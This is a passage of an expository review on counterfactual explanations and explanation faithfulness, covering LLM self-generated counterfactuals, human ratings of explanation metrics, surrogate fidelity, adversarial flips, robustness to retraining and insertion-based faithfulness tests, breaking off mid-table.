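Mayne and colleagues checked several other explanations for the low validity. They had already found, by repeating the income task, that unstable predictions could explain only a few of Llama's failures. Running the models at temperature 1 hardly changed the averages. Twenty rewordings of each request for a counterfactual also made little difference, and none led Llama to make edits that were both valid and minimal.

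The choice of distance didn't explain the result. With three other distances, including one based on sentence embeddings, Llama's validity under the second request was 12% or 13%, compared with 15% for Gower's. (The paper labels this as a test on house prices, but the figures it gives for Gower's distance match those for the income task.)

Some models might have failed because they were bad at the arithmetic. To test this, the researchers gave each model one house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance. Guessing would give 25%. Gemma, Llama, Claude and GPT-4.1 scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their failures. But o3 and the two DeepSeek models, which write out their reasoning before answering, scored between 98% and 100% and still failed on most of the minimal counterfactuals.

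The remaining possible cause is poor self-prediction. To find a small edit that works, a model has to predict how it would answer a slightly different question. The researchers read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning texts on the house-price task and found no explicit attempt to do this. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general, and often wrote as if some other system would judge the result. The researchers then instructed it to follow a six-step procedure that involved proposing an edit, predicting its own answer, adjusting the edit and repeating this for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033.

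In one of the resulting texts, the model had to bring a 10,000-square-foot house below $1.5 million. It correctly worked out that removing 500 square feet was the smallest change available, but it guessed at the effect, choosing this edit because it "might be enough".

The models had to guess at a counterfactual without testing it, whereas a search algorithm runs the explained model on each candidate edit. If a model could test candidates on a fresh copy of itself, it would find the exact minimum on a table this small by working through the cases in order of distance. The experiment therefore tests what models can report about themselves unaided.

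### Text edits without a known minimum

Kalyvas and colleagues are more positive about self-generated counterfactuals. They conclude that these counterfactuals can be useful evidence about what a model relies on, provided someone tests them. All their prompts asked for minimal changes, so the high flip rates of their larger models on movie reviews and e-SNLI seem to contradict the results from the tables.

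They used two measures of how close an edit was to the original. One was the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The other, which they call closeness, is based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other:

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

In one example, the model turns "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit takes four word replacements and three word deletions. The longer sentence has 11 words, so the closeness is 1 − 7/11 = 0.36.

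Closeness measures d(x, x′), the size of the edit, but excess distance also requires d(x, x*), the size of the smallest edit that would have worked. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B had an average closeness of 0.88 on movie reviews with the plain prompt. In a 200-word review, that would mean changing about 24 words. The closeness would be the same whether flipping the model's prediction required all 24 changes, making the edit minimal, or only one, making the edit 24 times as large as necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues accept this limit and say that they do not claim to have found the smallest possible edits.

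Closeness can also be high because the model changed the text too little. With one of the prompts, the smallest Llama model had an average closeness of 0.83 on movie reviews, but it flipped only 3.5% of its predictions.

The difference in tone between the two papers has little to do with the models. Llama 3.3 70B had a validity of 10% to 25% when Mayne and colleagues asked for minimal edits to their tables, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B flipped 82% of its predictions on movie reviews and 87% on e-SNLI.

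The tasks matter much more. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is a small edit by word count, but it can move a review far across the boundary between negative and positive. A model can make such a change without predicting exactly where its boundary lies. In a table of houses, a small edit usually has a small effect, so the model has to predict whether 4,500 square feet is enough or whether it takes 5,000. The text experiment also did not penalize overshooting, so an edit that replaced every negative word counted as a flip even if replacing one word would have been enough. Its flip rates are therefore more comparable to those from Mayne and colleagues' first request, which were also high.

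The rise in flip rate with model size is also compatible with the tables. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success, but the smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and most of the rise that Kalyvas and colleagues found happens below that size. Between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the average flip rate went from 89% to 87% on movie reviews and stayed at 94% on e-SNLI. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory, and found that larger quantised models sometimes wrote worse counterfactuals than smaller models at full precision.

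### Whether the edits fall on the evidence people marked

Without a known minimum, Kalyvas and colleagues looked for another way to tell a well-aimed edit from a rewrite. Their datasets include annotations in which people marked the words that justify the correct label. The new measure, evidence-supported modification precision, is the share of a model's changes that fall inside the marked words:

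precision = changes inside the marked words / all changes

Suppose people had marked "dull, predictable" and "failed to engage" in the sentence about the movie. Five of the seven changes fall inside those words, and the deletions of "the" and "audience" fall outside, so the precision is 5/7, or 71%.

Precision rose with model size (rank correlation 0.78). On movie reviews, averaged over the three prompting methods, it rose from 33% for the smallest Llama model to 50% for the largest, and from 30% to 59% for Qwen. On e-SNLI, the largest models in both families reached about 50%. Size correlated much more weakly with closeness (0.32) and embedding similarity (0.16), so the larger models were not flipping more predictions simply by rewriting more of the text. This is the study's best evidence that they could partly identify which words mattered, although about half of their changes were to words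 that people had not marked.

High precision does not prove that an edit explains the model, because the annotations record what people consider relevant, and the model may rely on something else. If a sentiment classifier had learned to associate a certain director's name with bad reviews, changing only that name would be very informative, but the edit's precision would be 0%.

Precision can improve while validity gets worse, as one of the prompting methods shows. Under this method, the model had to list the words that had caused its prediction and then change only a minimal set of them. This gave the highest precision and the highest closeness in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also lowered the flip rate, but on average this is true only in comparison with the method that kept the earlier conversation in view. Across all 20 combinations,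 the average flip rate was 62% with the plain prompt, 63% with the word list and 65% with the conversation. The clearest loss was on movie reviews, where the flip rates of the two largest Qwen models fell from 92% and 94% with the plain prompt to 82% and 83% with the word list. Those models' edits looked more human and were closer to minimal, but they were less reliable as claims about the model.

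### Whether people prefer smaller edits

Developers often justify minimality by saying that small changes are easier for people to understand and act on. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether the usual scores match what people think of an explanation. They used 85 valid counterfactuals for a classifier trained on three datasets, about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each of 167 online participants answered five questions about each of 12 counterfactuals, such as whether the explanation was plausible or satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into one quality score and compared it with seven computed metrics. Two of these metrics measure the size of an edit. Sparsity is the number of features changed, and proximity is the total amount of change.

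Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the quality score. The trust score compares how close the edited case is to real cases of the predicted class and to those of other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for all the other metrics, including sparsity and proximity, were between −0.1 and 0.1.

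The overall figures partly hide opposite patterns in the individual datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity and two other metrics had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with several of the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity levels, most correlations were positive, from which they infer that people preferred more comprehensive explanations. For heart disease, there were no significant correlations.

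The directions of these correlations are uncertain, however, because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the researchers used the raw numbers, a negative correlation would mean that people gave better ratings to larger changes. The main finding, that the relation between the metrics and the ratings varies between datasets, would hold either way.

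Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven metrics. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in ratings that a prediction accounts for, which is negative if the prediction does worse than always guessing the average. Most of the R² values were negative. The best combination reached 0.33 for satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the example they report in most detail. The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only large effects. It is good evidence against using these metrics instead of asking people, but it can't rule out a moderate preference for small edits.

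An earlier dataset called CounterEval gives a better idea of what people value. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual algorithms, altering some to include clearly bad explanations. In one scenario, a person at increased risk of diabetes learns that she would need to lower her glucose level from 173 to 130 and raise her insulin level from 160 to 181. The researchers recruited 206 people to rate every scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and excluded 10 for careless answers. All seven qualities correlated positively with satisfaction.

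*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) then estimated how much each quality contributed to satisfaction with the others held constant. Feasibility (whether the changes are realistic) and trust (whether the person believes they would bring about the outcome) mattered most. One extra point for either, on a scale of 1 to 6, went with about 0.36 extra points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. The seven ratings accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. That figure is probably inflated, because the same people gave all the ratings at the same time, and someone who likes an explanation tends to rate it highly on everything.

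The survey's trust ratings reflect participants' beliefs about validity. People want edits that would work, but the participants could not run the model, so they could only judge whether an edit sounded as if it would work. Edit D might well have earned a high rating, even though it leaves our applicant just short of the threshold.

Participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex). The average was −0.26, slightly on the simple side, and the most satisfying explanations were generally close to 0. These ratings give little support to the idea that simpler is always better. Changing as few features as possible may leave people feeling that the explanation is incomplete.

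Feasibility is more closely related to the size of an edit, since the researchers varied it partly by changing the size of the suggested change, such as a pay rise of €10,000 instead of €1,000. But calculated distance is only a rough substitute for the effort a change would take. Our loan applicant could also get approval by earning 2 more and repaying 6 of her debt. By absolute differences, that edit has a size of 8 and an excess distance of 3, so it counts as worse than edit A, even though it is better advice if she has savings and no prospect of a large raise.

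## Whether a valid counterfactual is thereby faithful

Edit B is valid, although it includes a wedding, which has no effect on the output of the lender's model. Whether including the wedding makes the edit unfaithful depends partly on what researchers mean by "fidelity". They first used the term for a measure of agreement between two models.

### Agreement between two models

Some explainers train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the one being explained, and present the surrogate as the explanation. Fidelity then measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original model's.

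A well-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, copies with some of the words deleted), runs the explained model on each, and fits a short weighted sum of features to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They ask only for local fidelity, which means that the surrogate has to match the model near the input in question. They measure the mismatch as follows:

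L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, where f(z) is the model's output, g(z) is the surrogate's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input. For example, a surrogate that computed our lender's score as income minus 15 would be right for every applicant with a debt of 30. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 26, the lender's score is 27 and the surrogate's is 25. The squared difference is 4, so this applicant adds 4π(z) to L.

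A surrogate can also supply counterfactuals. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which generates about 1,000 made-up cases similar to the one being explained, aiming for half with each decision. It then trains a decision tree on the model's answers to sort cases by a series of simple conditions. In the paper's example, the tree refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 but would approve the same clerk with an income just above 900, so LORE offers that income as a counterfactual.

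The experiments covered three datasets about people and three kinds of model. On their training cases, the trees matched the explained models almost perfectly, with an average fidelity of 0.993 out of 1, but they agreed with the models on only 58.8% of the counterfactuals. Every counterfactual flips the tree's decision by construction, so about 41% of them failed to flip the model's decision. This is probably because LORE places its counterfactuals just across the tree's decision boundary, where a slight error in the boundary is enough to make them invalid.

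Explainers that run the model on each candidate edit avoid this problem. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, write that valid counterfactuals of this kind have "full local fidelity by construction", but argue that this is not enough.

### The argument that validity is enough

The argument for stopping at validity is that someone who offers a counterfactual explanation claims only that the model would give a different output for x′. Running the model on x′ checks that claim. If the claim is true and there is nothing else to check, the explanation is faithful. Researchers who use the flip rate to measure faithfulness, as Kalyvas and colleagues do, rely on something like this argument. It is attractive because no single run of the model would settle whether an explanation in words, such as "we refused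 you because of your income", is true.

Running the model checks the claim, provided that its outputs are stable and that it evaluates the edit in a fresh context. The weak point is the assumption about what the claim is. Read literally, edit B means only that the model would approve a married applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 30, which is true. But an applicant who receives edit B after a refusal will probably assume that both changes are there for a reason, which validity does not guarantee. Nor does it guarantee that an income of 46 would work as well as 45, or that the advice will still hold when she reapplies, though she may assume these too.

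A test of fidelity has to cover at least some of the inferences people will draw from an explanation, because they ask for explanations to find out what the decision depended on. If the test ignored the applicant's inferences, any application that the model approves would count as a faithful explanation of why she was refused, including one from a stranger who has nothing in common with her.

### Undoing the changes

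We can test whether each change in an edit was needed by undoing that change alone and running the model again. If we start from edit B and restore "single", the score stays at 30 and the model still approves. If we instead restore the income of 40, the score falls to 25 and the model refuses. Only the income change was needed, so edit B falsely suggests that being single was a reason for the refusal.

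This test can be misleading if an edit changes more than necessary. Suppose an explainer proposes an income of 45 and a debt of 20.

| Version | Income | Debt | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full edit | 45 | 20 | 35 | approve |
| Raise undone | 40 | 20 | 30 | approve |
| Repayment undone | 45 | 30 | 30 | approve |
| Both undone | 40 | 30 | 25 | refuse |

The model still approves if we undo either the raise or the repayment alone, because each is sufficient for approval. By the reasoning we used for edit B, neither change would matter, but undoing both brings the refusal back.

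To distinguish this case from the irrelevant wedding, we have to undo changes in combination. Restoring "single" never alters the output, whatever the income is, but undoing the repayment does alter it if the income is 40. An edit with k changes has 2ᵏ versions, including the original and the full edit, so two changes give 4 versions and the seven word changes in Kalyvas and colleagues' example movie review give 128. Testing every version soon becomes impractical for a long text.

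A procedure that takes less computation is to undo one change, leave it undone if the prediction stays flipped, and continue until undoing any remaining change would bring the old prediction back. Starting from an income of 45 and a debt of 20, we get either the raise alone or the repayment alone, depending on which we try to undo first. Both results are correct, but each leaves out a feature the model uses. An edit can therefore contain no false reasons and still be far from a full account of the decision.

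The procedure doesn't catch changes that are too large, either. From edit C, with an income of 100 and no debt, we can undo the repayment and the model will still approve. Undoing the raise as well would bring back the refusal, so we stop at an income of 100, although 45 would have been enough. With text, undoing one change can also produce a sentence nobody would write, such as "The movie was engaging, predictable, and pleasantly surprising". The model's output for such a sentence may be poor evidence about how it treats ordinary reviews.

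Requiring minimality would solve some of these problems. If the distance measure counts every change, the nearest valid counterfactual can't include an irrelevant change, because removing it would give a nearer valid counterfactual. Validity and minimality together give a sensible answer for the loan model, but the smallest valid edits for image classifiers are often the least informative.

### Three ways to turn a nine into a seven

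Altmeyer and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to try to generate counterfactuals that are faithful in a stronger sense than validity. They use "fidelity" for agreement with the model's predictions and "faithfulness" for the stronger property.

Their opening example uses a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. They took an image that the network correctly classified as a nine and used three explainers to turn it into a seven. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which keeps the change small, produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine. A method by Schut and colleagues, which tries to make the network confident in the new label, produced what looked like an adversarial example. A third, REVISE, produced an image that looked much more like a real seven. The network gave all three images a very high probability of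 being a seven.

All three edits are valid, so we can't use validity to judge which one best reflects how the classifier recognises sevens, and we can't judge by their appearance either. REVISE searches for its edit using a generative model, a separate network trained to produce realistic digits. Its seven may look right because of what the generative model has learned, even if the classifier has learned nothing similar.

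Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it is consistent with real examples of the target class, and faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about that class. To find out what a model has learned about sevens, they start from a random image and repeatedly adjust it to raise the model's raw score for "seven", with a little random noise at each step. Doing this many times gives a set of samples that the model treats as good examples of a seven, whether or not a person would recognise them. The measure is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples:

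unfaithfulness(x′) = (1/n) × Σ dist(x′, sᵢ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the samples, and a lower value is better. Implausibility is the same average with real training examples of the target class in place of the samples.

Their own explainer, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual search, one for edits that get a low raw score for the target class and one for edits the model is uncertain about. The table compares ECCCo with two of the other explainers on a dataset of Californian house prices. The researchers tested a group of ordinary neural networks and a group also trained to generate realistic data.

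| Explainer | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, generative networks | Implausibility, generative networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's edits were the most faithful by this measure and the least realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had not learned what realistic cases look like, a problem that REVISE's more natural edits would have hidden. For the generative networks, ECCCo and REVISE were almost equal on both measures, so realism and faithfulness need not conflict if the model has learned realistic patterns. On handwritten digits the differences were much smaller. For the simplest network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 with ECCCo and 0.247 with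 the method of Wachter and colleagues.

ECCCo leads partly because its search rewards the same raw score that the sampling procedure raises. The measure also gives odd results for our loan model. The lender's score goes up with every extra thousand of income, so the samples would drift towards very high incomes and very low debts. Edit C would be closer to these samples than edit A and so would count as more faithful, although A shows where the threshold is. Edits A and B would count as about equally faithful, because marital status has no effect on the score and would vary at random among the samples.

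The measure therefore can't detect a false reason like the wedding, though it can detect an edit that looks convincing only because a generative model improved it. Altmeyer and colleagues found that more faithful counterfactuals were generally further from the original input, so an explainer that scores well on their measure will often score badly on minimality.

### Flips that survive on a copy of the model

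Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, define fidelity differently, requiring the change to be realistic and the classifier to respond to it strongly. Image classifiers have many small irregularities where the output changes abruptly in a way that doesn't represent the classifier's general behavior. An explainer that accepts any flip in the predicted class may find only the nearest irregularity.

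Their first measure tests whether a flip depends on the classifier's exact weights. They train a copy, a new network that learns to imitate the explained classifier but starts from different random weights, and run it on the same edits. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip the copy:

NA = flips that also occur on the copy / all flips on the explained classifier

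If 80 edits flip the classifier and 60 of them also flip the copy, NA is 75%.

Their second measure, the dominant rate, tests whether the edits change the feature that matters most to the classifier:

DR = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often one feature prevails over a competing one in the classifier's predictions, and R_actual is how often the counterfactuals change that dominant feature. One dataset, Square, consists of artificial images of a square on a plain background. The correct label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness is correlated with it in the training images, and the classifier learns to use the background instead. Suppose the classifier follows the background in 90% of the images where the two disagree. If only 45% of the counterfactuals mainly change the background, DR is R_actual/R_true = 0.45/0.90, or 50%, so the explainer understates the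 classifier's reliance on the background.

The table compares DiME, an existing explainer, with SCE, the paper's own method. In the face images, a copyright tag in the corner is correlated with smiling. In the tissue images, the hospital that supplied the sample is correlated with malignancy. The last column is the flip rate times NA, which is the share of all inputs for which the edit flipped both the classifier and the copy.

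| Dataset | Explainer | Flip rate | NA | DR | Flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Square | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 96.1% |
| Faces with a tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 11.0% |
| Faces with a tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 94.0% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | 41.5% |
| Tissue | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 53.0% |

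On the tissue images, DiME had a far higher flip rate than SCE, but more than half of its flips disappeared on the copy of the classifier, and it hardly ever changed the dominant feature. High validity therefore doesn't guarantee fidelity in this sense. The size of SCE's advantage in fidelity is less certain, because SCE searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier and NA is measured on another copy. NA also excludes failed edits, so an explainer called ACE scored 100% on Square despite flipping only 3.4% of the predictions.

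Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent had already proposed an "oracle score" in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021). It is the share of counterfactuals to which a separately trained classifier, the oracle, gives the same label as the classifier being explained. They assumed that tiny adversarial changes usually work on only one model. With one of the explainers they tested on photographs of faces, 81% of the edits changed the explained classifier's label, but the oracle gave the new label to only 33% of those valid edits.

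Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that the score may reflect the oracle more than the classifier being explained, and one of their experiments supports this. They scored the same edited digits twice, using two scales for the pixel values and training a new oracle for each. The method of Wachter and colleagues scored 73% with one oracle and 48% with the other.

A copy of the explained model is better suited to testing fidelity than an oracle trained on the correct labels, because the copy also learns the model's mistakes. If the lender's model did use marital status, a good copy would too, so an edit that exposed this would still pass the test.

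In October 2026, a follow-up paper by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, revised these measures and set out three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. The counterfactual has to be a realistic image, very similar images have to receive the same new label, and the change has to point in the direction in which the classifier's output changes most, at a right angle to the decision boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly for real photographs, so the paper still relies on indirect measures.

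The new version of the non-adversarial rate divides by all inputs, as in the last column of the table. The paper also replaces the dominant rate with a score called unbiasedness:

unbiasedness = exp(−|ln r|)

Here r is a ratio much like the old dominant rate. The score is r if r is below 1, and 1/r if r is above 1. A ratio of 1.039, like SCE's on Square, would give a score of about 0.96. An explainer now scores lower for exaggerating the dominant feature as well as for neglecting it.

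The most important addition is a warning about the whole approach. Some adversarial patterns fool almost every classifier trained on the same data. An edit that used such a pattern would flip the copy as well and could pass all of these tests without changing anything meaningful in the image. The 2026 paper therefore gives most weight to a different measure, Gain, which tests whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A teacher (a person or a model that knows which feature should matter) picks out the edits that flipped the prediction by changing only an irrelevant feature. The researchers add these to the training data with their original labels and retrain the classifier. Gain is the share of the errors that this removes:

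Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A rise in accuracy from 60% to 90% would be a Gain of 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

The two kinds of measure can rank methods differently. When the task was to change whether a classifier labelled a person as blond, 96.5% of SCE's flips also worked on the copy, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE, the researchers' new method. SCE also had a slightly higher unbiasedness score (77.9% against 72.3%), but DiDAE had a higher Gain (35.5% against 23.4%). In a random sample of the images, SCE had often flipped the prediction by adding masks and textures to the faces instead of changing the hair. SCE's figures come from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the images show that a flip can also work on a copy without being a realistic change.

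Gain is not a pure measure of fidelity either. It depends on the teacher, and it counts only improvements in accuracy on ordinary images. An edit showing that invisible noise could cause the classifier to mislabel an image would reveal a real weakness but contribute nothing to Gain.

### Whether an adversarial flip misrepresents the model

It is hard to define counterfactual explanations in a way that excludes adversarial examples, because both satisfy the same formula. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) asks why people find only one of the two explanatory. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derived limits on how much their results can differ.

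Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in their relation to the true label and in how large a change they allow. The model must be wrong about an adversarial example but can be right about a counterfactual. The same edit can still be both.

Suppose the loan model also approves anyone with an income of exactly 41.3, a quirk left over from training. The nearest counterfactual for our applicant is now an income of 41.3. This counterfactual is valid and minimal, and undoing its only change brings back the refusal, but the model would still refuse her at 41.2 or 41.4.

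There is a good case for calling this explanation faithful. The model would approve her at 41.3, and an explanation should describe the model as it is, including its defects. If developers discard every edit that looks strange, they will make a defective model look sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, describe a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. An explainer that allowed only sensible-looking reasons would have concealed that reliance.

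Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people who see an unexpected explanation can't tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. If the explanation is a valid counterfactual, they can at least be sure that the change in prediction comes from the model, not the explainer.

The argument against calling such a counterfactual faithful is that the quirk played no part in the refusal. The model refused our applicant because her score was below 30, as it does with nearly everyone it refuses, and we learn nothing about that rule from an income of 41.3. The problem is worse in image classifiers because irregularities are so common. If an explainer can find an adversarial flip near almost any image, it will find one whether the classifier relies on the square or on the background, so the flip is not evidence for either.

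Both sides are right, but about different questions. An income of 41.3 is the smallest change that would get the loan approved, but it is misleading as an account of what the refusal depended on. A developer looking for weaknesses should want to see such flips, but nobody should present them to an applicant as the reason for a decision. A simple way to detect them is to run the model on a few neighbouring cases. If the model approves the loan at 41.3 but refuses it at 41.2 and 41.4, the approval is a quirk of the model.

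The copy test helps with the same distinction, but it doesn't show that a flip is false. A flip that fails on the copy still happens on the lender's own model, which determines whether our applicant gets her loan.

### Validity after retraining

Lenders update their models, so an applicant may follow a counterfactual's advice exactly and face a different model when she reapplies. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for producing counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes. The usual test is validity after retraining, the percentage of counterfactuals that remain valid after researchers retrain the model on newer data, on a different part of the same data, or from a different random starting point.

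Edits that land exactly on the decision boundary are the easiest to invalidate. If retraining raised the lender's threshold from 30 to 31, edit A would fail, and our applicant would need an income of 46 instead of 45. Some methods therefore look for an edit that works under every small change to the model's parameters. Suppose we expect the weight on income to stay between 0.98 and 1.02. In the worst case, an income of 45 gives a score of 0.98 × 45 − 15 = 29.1, which is too low. The applicant would need 45/0.98, or about 45.9, to be sure of approval. The extra 0.9 makes the edit less minimal, but she may well prefer the margin of safety.

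A common way to get such a margin is to choose counterfactuals that the model scores highly. According to Jiang and colleagues, this may not be enough for complex models. Our example lender's model could give an income of 41.3 a very high score, yet might reject it after the next update. Some methods therefore also require high scores for the cases around the counterfactual. One measure, counterfactual stability, takes random points near the counterfactual and calculates the average and spread of their scores. An income of 41.3 would have low stability because the model rejects nearly all nearby incomes.

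A counterfactual that fails after retraining may still have been faithful to the old model. If the lender has deliberately tightened its policy, edit A correctly described the old model and is now out of date. The failure is more worrying if the lender retrained on much the same data and its decisions hardly changed. The edit may then have depended on an accident of the old weights, although edits right on the boundary can also fail after a harmless shift. We can tell these two cases apart by checking whether a slightly larger change in the same direction works on the new model. An income of 46 probably would work, whereas going from 41.3 to 42.3 would not help.

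Jiang and colleagues describe a related problem called model multiplicity. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but give different results for the same person, and a counterfactual for one model may be invalid for the others. If our applicant's counterfactual is valid only for the model the lender happened to choose, it can still faithfully explain that model's decision, but it shouldn't be treated as evidence about what makes someone a good credit risk.

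## Testing stated reasons by changing the input

A lender can also explain a refusal in words: "We refused you because of your low income." Since we can't run that sentence through the model, we can test the explanation by raising the applicant's income and running the model again to see whether the decision depends on income.

Most research on such tests concerns language models that explain their own answers. The model may write its explanation after the answer, or it may first write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then answer with that text in its context. Models learn to write both kinds of explanation mainly from human writing, so an explanation can resemble what a person would say without describing how the model reached its answer.

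### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case.

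"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. It also argues that showing that explanations help people do their work is not enough. It gives the example of a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would not show which words the system relied on.

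They also exclude gold labels, the correct answers that human annotators supply. Gold labels reflect what people think the model should do, but we want to explain its mistakes as well as its successes. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of edits that fall on words people marked, which by this standard is evidence of plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject labelling explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, and would rather measure how faithful they are for a given model, task or type of input. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the process.

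### Inserting words that change the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, avoided human judgment by introducing a possible reason for the model's answer to change. They inserted a word or short phrase into the input and ran the model again. If the insertion changed the answer, they counted the new explanation as unfaithful when it did not mention the inserted text.

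In one example, the model had to say how two statements were related. The first described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", meaning that the second might or might not be true, and explained that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second statement changed the answer to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the suit's color.

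The researchers tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, and they also trained a second model to write insertions that would change the answer. They tested T5-base, which is very small by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The highest failure rate was 59%, on a set of commonsense questions. The researchers found an insertion that changed the answer for 67% of these questions, and for 88% of those, the explanation did not mention the inserted words. The highest failure rates on the other two datasets were 37% and 52%. All of these rates depend on how many insertions the researchers tried per question, since trying more could have revealed more failures.

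In a second test, they built a new input from the explanation. One model had to choose which of two sentences violated common sense, "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly chose the second and generated the explanation "Monkeys have short necks". The researchers then replaced the sentence about giraffes with this explanation and ran the model again. This time it chose "Monkeys have short necks" as the violation. Up to 40% of explanations on this dataset failed this way.

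A failure on the insertion test shows that the explanation left out something that changed the answer, though Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the explanation may still be accurate. A pass is much less informative, because a model can pass without identifying which words mattered.

### Comparing mentions with the size of the effect

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed this out and proposed checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They also replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed with a measure of how far the model's probabilities moved, the total variation distance:

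TVD = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the insertion. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. For example, in one pair of statements, one described a carriage pulled by four horses and the other claimed that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75% to 5% and raised that of "contradiction" from 24% to 94%, a distance of 0.70. The model explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, which counts as mentioning the inserted word.

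Over many insertions, the score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. To see how this differs from the first test, suppose a language model reads a loan application written in prose and approves it. We then insert one word at a time and compare two styles of explanation.

| Insertion | TVD | Answer changes | Explanation that lists everything | Selective explanation |
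|---|---|---|---|---|
| "temporary" job | 0.8 | yes | mentions it | mentions it |
| "overdue" debt | 0.6 | yes | mentions it | mentions it |
| "rented" flat | 0.2 | no | mentions it | omits it |
| "blue" car | 0.0 | no | mentions it | omits it |

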